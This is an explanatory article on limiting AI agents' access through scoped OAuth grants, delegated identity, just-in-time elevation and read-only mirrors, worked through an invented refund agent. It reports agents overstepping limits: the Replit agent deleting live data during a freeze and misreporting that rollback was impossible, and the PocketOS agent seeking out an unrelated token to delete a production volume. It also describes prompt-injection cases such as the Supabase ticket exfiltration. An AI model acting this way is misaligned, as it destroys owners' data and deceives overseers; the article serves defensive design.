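# Narrow access for AI agents: scoped OAuth grants, delegated identity, just-in-time elevation and read-only curated mirrors

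## What access means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or refunding a customer, and ordinary software carries them out. What the agent can do depends on the credentials and data connections its operator gives it, so an operator can limit the damage from the model's bad choices by granting less access. Operators do this in four ways: they can issue a token that covers only named operations, tie the agent's identity to the person it acts for, grant permission only while a task needs it, or give the agent a reduced, read-only copy of the data. All four rely on mechanisms that predate language models.

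### How a request reaches the data

An invented online shop, with made-up figures, lets us compare different limits on access in numbers. The shop has 200,000 customers and a production database of 60 tables, which holds the live records the business depends on. Its refund agent answers complaints, and each task typically concerns one customer and one order. The agent connects to the database through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a member of staff. This account can read and write every table at any time.

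Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model receives the message and a list of tools it can request, but it cannot access the database directly. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result returns to the conversation. The lamp complaint takes four such rounds, in which the model proposes to read the customer's record, then the order, then the payment, and finally to write a refund. Each time, the agent's program turns the proposal into a call, attaches a credential and sends it to the database service, which checks the credential and either performs the operation or refuses.

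The credential is often an access token, a string that a program presents to a service to show what it is allowed to do. A bearer token works for whoever holds it.

The service checks who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial that papers on agents still cite, pictured a wall around each protected object, with a guard at a door in the wall. The guard needs a reliable way to identify visitors and a record of who may pass. An agent seems at first to fit this picture without any changes, and South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats it as one more client application. South's full authorization question is whether this agent may perform this action, on behalf of this entity, at this time. An operator can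 set a limit on each of those parts. The shop's service account is allowed to do everything, so the service identifies it correctly but never refuses it anything.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could tell the model, in its standing instructions, to look only at the order in question. That would affect what the model proposes but not what the database service accepts, because the service never receives the instruction.

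*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep such instructions. It drew 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what they were asked to do, and ran each task on 24 combinations of model, effort setting and agent software. The unauthorized action was technically possible by design, and agents took it in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning effort made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent gives her the list but has already archived and deleted several on its own. No attacker was involved in that case, and in a controlled comparison, ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious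 text did (17.6%).

Prompt injection is malicious text placed in material that an agent reads, written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the screening system to approve him. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the standard defence against similar attacks on databases, which keeps commands apart from data, has no equivalent in a language model, because the model only predicts the next token from the text it is given. Developers may therefore never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. The message about the lamp could also contain a hidden line, such as a request for last month's orders.

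David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a reference to the problem Hardy (1988) describes in *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells the "nearly true story" of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

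Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and had no way to mark which one it was using for which file. A program with legitimate authority becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. The refund agent fits this description closely, because it uses the shop's authority to act on a stranger's words. Programmers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C doubts that they can repair a language model. He therefore asks for safeguards that constrain the system's actions and do not themselves run on a language model.

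*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) isolates the effect of such a safeguard. In 128 hand-written scenarios, five small models read injected text and then made their next request. Hagverdiyev froze each request and submitted it unchanged to a service, once with a broad token and then with narrow tokens that named the task's actions and resources. The models made 2,054 requests outside the task. With the broad token, 1,649 of these went through, making up between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. With the narrow tokens, none went through, and the service refused no request that the task permitted.

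That zero is nearly true by definition, because Hagverdiyev wrote out the authority of each task by hand, enforced that same list, and counted only requests outside it as harmful. The rates for the broad token come from models of three to eight billion parameters and are probably a poor guide to current frontier models. The narrow token's result depends on the list rather than the quality of the model, because the check never consults the model. Every one of the tokens would allow a refund for a lamp that in fact arrived intact, since the request is within the limit.

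### Why agents strain permission design

Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for enforcing limits on access. Under least privilege, every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, mainly so that an accident or error does less damage. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and that designers are suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. They also recommended refusing access unless something explicitly permits it, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block legitimate work, which people notice, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps for years.

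Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, turn these principles into a test of whether an agent can exceed its delegated authority when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. They report that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, ship with no authorization layer, so the operator has to add one. Both work for a company that sells such a layer, but the toolkits' makers do not claim to provide one.

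Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. This is feasible for a conventional program, because the programmer has written down every call it can make. In their survey of recent work, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. The agent learns what it needs as it looks things up. It may find that the lamp was a gift somebody else paid for, or half of an order that shipped in two parcels, and then need a record that nobody foresaw. An operator who allows for every such case in advance has to make the grant broad, but if the grant covers only the usual case, the agent has to stop and ask. South sees the same conflict between authorizing in advance and least privilege, and warns that people who face thousands of approval requests start to approve them by reflex.

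The text an agent reads while working poses a separate difficulty, because only some of it should influence what the agent does. In one of Zhou and Zhang's cases, a user has allowed the agent to send a summary to a partner company's contact, and a trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice. A retrieved document then contains an instruction to copy Bob as well. The directory entry identifies the recipient the user has already authorized, while the document's instruction would add a new disclosure, but both reach the model as text. The refund agent faces the same difficulty, since it has to read the complaint to do its work, but the complaint justifies opening only one order.

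David C relays a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. In the shop, an agent reading the lamp message would then have no access to other customers' orders. It would also be unable to issue the refund if customers cannot issue their own, so the shop would have to grant at least that authority and decide how much more to grant with it.

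### The authority footprint

Comparing one grant with another takes a measure, and Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, provides one. A grant is the authority that an agent receives at one time, and Xu writes it as a set F of permissions. For each permission s, let M(s) be the set of operations that s allows. The authority footprint of the grant is then the union

A(F) = ⋃ M(s), over all s in F,

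or everything the holder can do, whether or not the task needs it. Write T for the set of operations that the task does need. The grant suffices for the task when T ⊆ A(F). The excess is A(F) minus T, and it is what a mistake or an injected instruction has to work with beyond the task itself.

The shop's service account can read and write 60 tables. If reading a table and writing to it count as separate operations, the account's footprint is 120 operations. The lamp refund needs only four of them (read customers, read orders, read payments and write refunds), so the excess is 116. Even if the shop removes all 116, the agent can still read the whole customers table, which holds 200,000 people, though the task concerns only one. If access to each customer's record counts separately, the agent still has an excess of 199,999 customers. The size of a footprint therefore depends on how finely one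 divides the operations, and an operator can usually restrict access only as finely as the permission system allows.

Dantuluri and Sundi ran a comparison of this kind in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked helper agent could reach all 8,100 if it had inherited a broad token, but only 1.5 on average, over 2,000 random scenarios, if its token was limited to its own job. The ratio depends on the size they chose for the environment. More generally, a broad token's reach grows with the environment, while a narrow token's reach depends on the task. If the shop adds a 61st table, the service account gains two operations and the refund still needs four.

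A task does not always have a single least-privilege grant. Two grants can both suffice even though neither contains the other and neither can lose a permission without failing the task. Xu gives the example of reading project metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One sufficient permission covers 286 methods in 10 services and allows writing to BigQuery. Another is read-only but covers 565 methods in 27 services. An operator who is worried about damage will prefer the read-only permission, while one who is worried about leaks will prefer the permission that covers fewer methods. Xu also generated tasks from the permission tables that vendors publish. Between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, had no single smallest grant, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. It is not known how often working agents encounter such tasks.

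The measure also takes T as fixed, although the agent partly chooses it. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that fetches a wider dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may be unnecessary even if it needs all of its permissions. They would have the agent first look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fall within its current grant G (A(π) ⊆ G), and ask for more only if it finds none.

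### Four things to narrow

A footprint records only the breadth of access. The same set A(F) describes a ten-minute grant and a ten-year one, and it does not show whom the agent is acting for. Besides limiting the operations, an operator can therefore limit whom the agent acts for, how long the grant lasts and the data itself.

| What the operator narrows | Method | The refund agent's starting point |
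|---|---|---|
| Operations | Scoped OAuth grant | Read and write on all 60 tables |
| Person acted for | Delegated identity | One service account, whoever the agent acts for |
| Time | Just-in-time elevation | In force 168 hours a week |
| Data | Read-only curated mirror | Live records of 200,000 customers |

A scoped grant removes permissions from F. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing limited tokens, and a scope is a named permission in such a token, for instance to read orders. Delegated identity ties each request to a person, so the service can limit the agent to what that person may do and the record shows both the agent and the person. Just-in-time elevation temporarily adds to the agent's permissions when a task requires it. This replaces standing access, which stays in force between tasks until someone removes it.

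A read-only curated mirror limits the data available to the agent, so the same read permission exposes less. It is a separate copy of selected rows and columns, kept up to date from production, and the agent can't write to it. The agent can use it for the first three steps of the lamp refund, but the fourth step is a write, which requires some way to reach the production system.

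## Full access to production data: benefits and failures

Broad access like that of the shop's service account is common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a count of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more authority than they needed. Some of this excess is due to neglect, but there are also good reasons to give an agent full access.

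### The case for full access

An agent with a live connection sees current data. If a colleague refunded a broken lamp an hour ago, the agent finds that refund in the database, while an agent that reads last night's copy might issue a second refund.

It can also follow leads that nobody listed in advance. DAPLab, a Columbia University group that studies data systems for agents, argues that agents increasingly fail because of missing information rather than bad reasoning, and that more capable agents need broader access to data and more room to explore. With full access, the refund agent can find the payment made by the relative who bought the lamp as a gift. It might also notice that forty other customers complained about the same lamp, which suggests a bad batch.

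Under a narrow grant, an agent must request approval whenever it unexpectedly needs access that the grant doesn't include. If the shop handles 20,000 complaints a year and one in twenty needs a record outside the grant, a thousand tasks a year wait for a member of staff. Some stop halfway, with the payment reversed but the order still marked as complete, which may be worse than not starting. The approvals may not add much protection either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts, although that figure doesn't show how many of the requests deserved approval.

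Full access also takes little engineering, because one credential covers every future task. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant with a broad GitHub token that gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarizing one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. With the broad token, the developer doesn't have to return to the settings page to change the assistant's access for each task.

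### Four kinds of harm

Four kinds of failure are possible, and they differ in whether a read-only credential would help and whether anyone can repair the damage.

| Harm | Example with the refund agent | Does read-only access prevent it? | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The agent deletes the orders table | Yes | A backup outside the agent's reach |
| Disclosure | The agent sends other customers' orders to whoever wrote the complaint | Only if the data would leave through a write | Nothing |
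| Overload | The agent searches every order ever placed while customers are trying to pay | No | Stopping the query, though the lost sales stay lost |
| Actions nobody can attribute | A refund appears in the log under the service account's name | No, since reads also go unattributed | Nothing, unless someone recorded the person at the time |

Data can be disclosed even if the agent makes no mistake. An outsider who steals its credential can read the same data directly, as in the 2025 theft of tokens from Salesloft's chat product Drift.

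The agent and the shop's checkout share one database server, so a heavy query from the agent can overload the server and slow payments. DAPLab points out that engineers designed databases and file systems for people, who act slowly, whereas agents act at machine speed and can affect several systems before anyone notices. None of the three cases below involved overload, and the main reason to take it seriously is ordinary experience with databases.

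When many requests arrive under one name, it is hard to trace an action to its source. The shop's log shows the same service account whether the agent acted on a genuine complaint, a manager's request or an injected instruction. DAPLab adds that there is a clear chain of responsibility when an employee makes a serious mistake, but an agent can't be held accountable, even though anyone can blame it.

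### Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He started using Replit in July 2025 and had a prototype within a few hours, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). He then built an app for SaaStr with a database of 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

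SaaStr says the team had not realised that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a ban on changes to the system, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran commands that deleted the live records. The agent told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried anyway and reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked.

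Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to panicking. That explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the model generated it afterwards in response to a question. The same agent's statement about the rollback was false.

The agent had write access to the live database. To build and test an app, it needed write access only to a development database, and during the freeze it needed none. A separate development database would have protected the live records even if the agent had deleted everything it could reach. Withdrawing write access during the freeze would also have prevented the deletion, but Lemkin found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit. The rollback later reduced the harm.

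Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent edits the development database, but publishing the app applies structural changes, including deleted tables and columns, to production. A user who publishes without checking could therefore still lose live data.

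### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder tells what happened on Friday 24 April 2026 in a post written about thirty hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). His coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The steps were these:

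1. The agent met a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

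The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that on 27 April he announced Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups, which Crane did not know about when he wrote his post.

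Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that the tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every one "is effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that a project token can cover a single environment. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating it did not make the choice obvious.

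Crane's claim is therefore too strong, but the narrower tokens might not have prevented the deletion. As Abdelwahab describes them, they limit which systems can be reached, not which operations are allowed. A token for managing a live service's domains probably needs access to production, and with that access it could also have deleted the production volume. (Railway also offers OAuth with finer permissions, but for outside apps that act for a user.) A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the deletion, as would keeping the token off the machine where the agent ran.

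The task needed access only to staging, and nobody had deliberately given the agent more. But its footprint was much larger because it could read a file that held a stronger credential. Parkinson and colleagues account for this by defining an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, directly or through any credential it can reach. In the notation of the previous section, the set of permissions F has to include those of every token the agent could find. An operator who counts only the tokens given to the agent will underestimate A(F).

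A delay would have reduced the harm, because Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes and would have had ample time to reverse the deletion. Railway already held volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours so that users could undo the deletion, but requests sent directly by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

Attribution also failed in this case, because the token identified only Crane's account and not the agent that sent the request. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's interface carried out the request as it would have for a deployment script. Crane could work out that the agent had sent it because he was using the agent at the time.

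### The Supabase demonstration, 2025

Supabase hosts databases and offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools on other systems. In mid-2025 a team called General Analysis showed how a customer's message could make an agent disclose private data through that server. The demonstration was staged, and no real company lost data.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes an example in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database as service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. One ticket contains instructions that an attacker has written for the agent. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the attacker told the agent to fetch private data and write it into a text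 field that the attacker could see. The attacker could then read the data by opening the ticket.

The developer's task needed read access to one table of tickets. The credential allowed reading and writing every row in the database, so the developer's row-level rules offered no protection.

A role that could read only the tickets table would have kept the other tables private, whatever instructions the message contained. Read-only access would have blocked the attacker's route, since the data left through a write. Supabase's documented read-only mode runs queries as a database user that cannot write, and switches off the other tools that make changes. But the agent could still read the private rows. If it could also send an email or open a web address, the data might leave that way, because the danger comes from combining private data, untrusted text and a channel to the outside.

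### What agents do with authority they do not need

The cases show that agents sometimes use excess authority, but not how often. Two benchmarks from 2026 test for this behavior with no attacker present. Both allow the agent to use every available tool and record whether it chooses a broader one than the task requires.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools that can each complete it, three with lower privilege and three with higher. To answer a question about a calendar, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads the calendar or one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files. Two language models had to agree that each tool could complete the task, and human reviewers then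 checked each scenario. The agent has up to five turns, and its calls to lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. Yang and colleagues count a scenario as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

Six of the eleven models used a higher-privilege tool in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate (64.9%), while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. The temporary errors account for much of this. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. Some of those later switches could be defended, since an agent that has seen two tools fail has some reason to try a different kind. But the errors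 had nothing to do with permissions, and the third lower-privilege tool was still available. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for a stronger credential when it met an obstacle in staging.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models choose skills and tools with more privilege than a task needs. A skill is a written procedure that tells an agent how to do a type of task, which tools it normally uses and where its authority ends. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file handling, with 20 skills and at least 56 tools in each area, ranked on five levels of privilege that the models do not see. In the first test, the models picked a skill for each of 600 requests. Depending on the model, between 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) and 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of the choices failed, nearly always because the skill was broader than necessary. In the second test, with 1,543 requests,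 the models read the full text of the right skill and then picked tools. They went outside the smallest sufficient set of tools in 43.8% to 61.2% of requests.

Failure rates in the second test rose to between 75.0% and 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient because it needed fewer details filled in. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice, and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

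Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an over-privileged tool in about 3% of ToolPrivBench scenarios but picked excess tools in 56.0% of requests in the second FORTIS test. Part of the gap probably arises because six tools with a clear contrast are easier to choose between than dozens that overlap. Part comes from the scoring. FORTIS formally defines any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, so an unnecessary read scores the same as a bulk deletion. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a deployed agent would do harm. The finding that over-privilege was more common when the narrow route was harder is more reliable, because it appeared in both benchmarks.

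Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. When Yang and colleagues trained two small models this way, one model's harm score on a separate safety test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Telling the model which tools are powerful also helps. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and stated each tool's privilege in its description. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models the main effect was that the agent tried the narrow tools before switching to a high-privilege one. Adding an instruction to use the least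 privilege worked better. With that instruction, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. Only withholding a high-privilege tool guarantees that the agent never uses it, but the agent then can't do any task that needs the tool.

### Whether the speed is worth the risk

A defender of full access can accept all of this and still argue that disasters are rare while the time saved is large. Let g be what full access gains on each task compared with narrow access, p the chance of a disaster on each task, and L the loss when one happens. On average, full access pays if

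g > p × L.

Suppose the shop gains £5 per complaint, or £100,000 a year, and a disaster would cost it £500,000. Full access then breaks even at one disaster per 100,000 complaints, or one every five years. If disasters are rarer than that, the shop is better off keeping its current service account.

The cases partly support this argument. Lemkin and Crane both got their data back, and Lemkin was using Replit again on 19 July, the day he reported that the rollback had worked. DAPLab itself notes that people weigh losses much more heavily than gains, so fear of a failure holds back adoption far more than the likelihood of that failure justifies.

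The probability p is hard to estimate. If the shop handles 20,000 complaints in a year without a disaster, a standard statistical rule gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3 in 20,000. At that rate the expected loss is £75 per complaint, fifteen times the gain. To bring the upper limit down to the break-even point, the shop would need 300,000 complaints without a disaster, which would take fifteen years. This also assumes that the risk stays constant, but in practice the shop will change models and attackers will change their messages.

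L is also hard to bound. According to DAPLab, the benefits of automation build up over time, while the losses are abrupt and, at present, effectively unlimited. It concludes that greater reliability is not enough and that the systems around an agent have to guarantee certain outcomes. A good average result is little help to a company if the first disaster puts it out of business. The two recoveries also depended on copies that the agents had not destroyed, and neither owner knew at first that he could get his data back. Backups don't help with disclosure, since nobody can recall data that a stranger has read. The people who bear the loss are often not the ones who gain. PocketOS's customers lost their Saturday bookings, and a leak at the shop would affect up to 200,000 people who gain nothing from faster refunds.

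The inequality also treats access as all or nothing. Most of the service account's 116 excess operations never help with a refund. For instance, the agent doesn't need to write to the payroll table, so removing that permission lowers L without changing g. The shop faces a trade-off only over access that sometimes helps, such as reading the payment record of the relative who bought the lamp.

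## Scoped OAuth grants

A scoped grant removes operations that an agent never needs, such as writing to the payroll table in the case of the refund agent. Most scoped grants use OAuth, which lets a person give an application access to a service through a token limited to certain scopes, without sharing a password. Databases usually expect an account and a password, so the shop would first build an order service in front of its database. Only the order service would use the powerful service account, and it would offer other programs a short list of operations, each under its own scope.

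### From request to token

Suppose the shop's support manager wants to connect the refund agent to the order service. A separate authorization server signs people in and issues tokens. The connection takes five steps:

1. The agent's application opens the manager's browser at the authorization server. The link names the application, the scopes it wants (orders.read and refunds.create) and the address to which the browser should return.
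2. The manager signs in and sees a consent page that lists the scopes. She approves them.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the application's address with a short code that works once.
4. The application sends the code straight to the authorization server, which gives it an access token in exchange.
5. The application attaches the token to each request it sends to the order service, and the order service checks the token before it does anything.

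The language model takes no part in this.

The code passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless: the application generates a secret before step 1, sends only a value derived from it, and must present the secret itself in step 4. A resource indicator (RFC 8707) is a field that names the service the application wants to use, so the authorization server can issue a token for that service alone. A refresh token is a longer-lived credential that lets the application replace an expired access token without asking the manager again.

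In step 5 the order service confirms that the token is genuine and then makes three checks.

| Check | A request that fails it |
|---|---|
| Expiry | The token ran out an hour ago |
| Audience (the service for which the token is valid) | The authorization server issued the token for the shop's newsletter service |
| Scope | The agent asks to change a price, which neither orders.read nor refunds.create allows |

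The audience check matters when several services trust the same authorization server. Without it, whoever runs the newsletter service could take a token that the agent sent there and use it to read orders.

### What two scopes leave open

In this order service, an order includes the customer's details and the payment, so the scope orders.read covers the first three steps of the lamp refund. The scope refunds.create covers the fourth. If we count operations by table, the agent's footprint falls from 120 to 4 and its excess from 116 to zero. An injected instruction can't make the agent drop a table, because the order service doesn't offer that operation.

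The scopes barely limit which customers the agent can reach. It can still read the orders of all 200,000 customers and refund any of them. A hidden instruction in the lamp message to fetch last month's orders would pass all three checks, because reading those orders is the same kind of operation as reading the lamp order. If each customer has one refundable order worth £50, refunds.create lets the agent refund £10 million.

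The order service can apply its own rules to refuse some of these requests, even when the token allows them. It can reject a second refund for the same order, or one larger than the price paid. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists relying on token scopes without such server-side checks as a common mistake. Limiting the amount and recipient of a particular refund requires a more specific permission than a scope name usually expresses.

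The same breadth keeps the agent useful, because without asking anyone it can still look up the order of the relative who bought the lamp as a gift. But it can no longer search the complaints table for forty other broken lamps, because the shop didn't grant it a scope for that.

### Choosing the smallest grant

Unlike the shop, which wrote its own scopes, an operator who connects an agent to Google's or Microsoft's services has to choose from the vendor's catalogue. Xu studied how often such a catalogue contains a single smallest grant for a task. The data came from tables the two companies publish, which cover 23,852 methods across 517 Google interfaces and 22,305 entries that link Microsoft Graph's 919 permissions to the endpoints they open (addresses to which a program can send requests). Nearly half of the Google methods that need a scope accept more than one, and one method accepts any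 of 73.

Xu built tasks from the structure of the tables, for example by taking every method that concerns one type of Google resource. A program then listed the minimal grants for each task. A grant is minimal if it suffices for the task and no other sufficient grant has a footprint that fits inside its own. About 30% of the Graph tasks had more than one minimal grant, compared with 3.2% of the Google resource tasks. Xu links the difference to Google's scopes, which divide each service more finely.

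When a task has several minimal grants, some can allow far more operations than others. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, the figures are 248 and 12,247. These are extreme cases. At the median, the widest minimal grant allowed 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest on Google, and 3.6 times as many for Graph permissions used on behalf of a signed-in employee.

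A single privilege score does not settle such choices. The read-only permission in the competing BigQuery pair reaches more methods than the other, but Xu counts only 61 that change something, compared with 144 under the other. The count is based mainly on the type of web request, and the 61 for a read-only scope suggests it is rough, though the order of the two is plausible. Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. Two of the permissions that let an application list and create OAuth grants have level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. In the two main modes of authorization, the levels tied for 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs of competing minimal grants. They also tied for about 61% of pairs in which one grant contained the other, so most of the problem is that four levels are too few.

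Xu also asked six frontier models, each from a different vendor, to choose among minimal grants. When the models saw only the grants' names, they picked the one that allowed the fewest operations in 54.6% of 588 decisions, and the widest in 20.6%. When Xu also told them how many operations each grant allowed, they picked the narrowest in 79.9% of another 588 decisions.

In a second test, Xu mixed minimal grants with larger ones and told the models to choose the grant that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. Models did far worse in FORTIS, but Xu's task was easier because it gave them a complete list of grants that would work. Even so, in 22.1% of the decisions they chose a grant that another option equalled or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk (operations, changes, services reached and administrative functions). It is better for an operator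 to work out the grant once, from the vendor's table, and fix it in the agent's configuration. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant.

Building up a grant in steps seems to rarely make it larger than necessary. In 23,448 artificial Google workflows, a program that took the narrowest scope at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

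Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these rates do not measure how often agents in real use face such a choice. The tables also omit limits on individual records, so they do not distinguish access to one customer's orders from access to every customer's orders.

### What an MCP client requests first

An operator can fix the scopes only if the agent's application asks for the right ones. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), that depends largely on the server. An MCP server, which could be the shop's order service, offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of the application that calls them. The protocol's *Authorization* specification, revised on 28 July 2026, sets out the rules.

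The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document that names the authorization server. The five steps above then follow, with PKCE. The client must include a resource indicator both when it asks for consent and when it exchanges the code. The server must reject tokens issued for any other service. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, the resource indicator ties a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports the feature, which the client can't ensure.

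The client chooses its first scopes in this order:

1. If the server's refusal names scopes, the client requests those.
2. If it names none, the client requests every scope in the server's published list, called scopes_supported.
3. If there is no such list, the client leaves the scope field out, and the authorization server decides what to grant.

The second rule can lead a client to request every scope. The Model Context Protocol project's working draft keeps the same order. *Security Best Practices* defends the rule on the ground that a general-purpose client does not know what each scope is for, so it should ask for all of them and let the authorization server and the user decide. That works only if the consent page lets the user remove individual scopes and the user knows which ones the agent needs. The support manager might know that a refund agent should not change prices, but someone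 connecting a tool for the first time will probably accept the whole list.

In the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to list only the minimum scopes for basic functions, with the client requesting more when an operation needs them. *Security Best Practices* warns servers against publishing every scope they have. An attacker who finds a broadly scoped token in a log can reach unrelated tools and data, and the owner can't revoke the token without interrupting all the work that depends on it. Long scope lists can also lead users to refuse consent altogether.

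Two reports from developers suggest that broad first requests happen. In a forum post, *Advertised Connected Apps scopes are not valid*, a developer describes connecting an app to Claude and receiving a request for all six advertised scopes, including full_access. An issue on the tracker of GitLab, a service for storing and building software, concerns a server that lists only one scope, mcp. Its writer suspects that some clients ignore that list and use the authorization server's list, which has more than 24 scopes. This is unconfirmed, but the two lists are easy to confuse because both are named scopes_supported. The authorization server's list covers every scope it can issue for any service.

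The shop can avoid the problem by naming orders.read and refunds.create in the first refusal. It should also configure the authorization server never to issue this agent any other scopes, in case the client asks for more.

All of this applies only to servers that a client reaches over the web and that require authorization, which the protocol makes optional. A server that runs as a program on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, typically a settings file. Whoever created such a credential chose its scopes, and a coding agent on the same machine may be able to read the credential, as happened at PocketOS.

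### What applications ask for

Consent protects a user only if applications request reasonable scopes and show them. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) examined whether applications that connect to Microsoft 365 do both. They found 8,232 add-ins in Microsoft's marketplace, but even after combining several sources, they had both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069 applications. Of the three ways they tried to install the same Wikipedia app, only the one through Teams gave any information about permissions beforehand.

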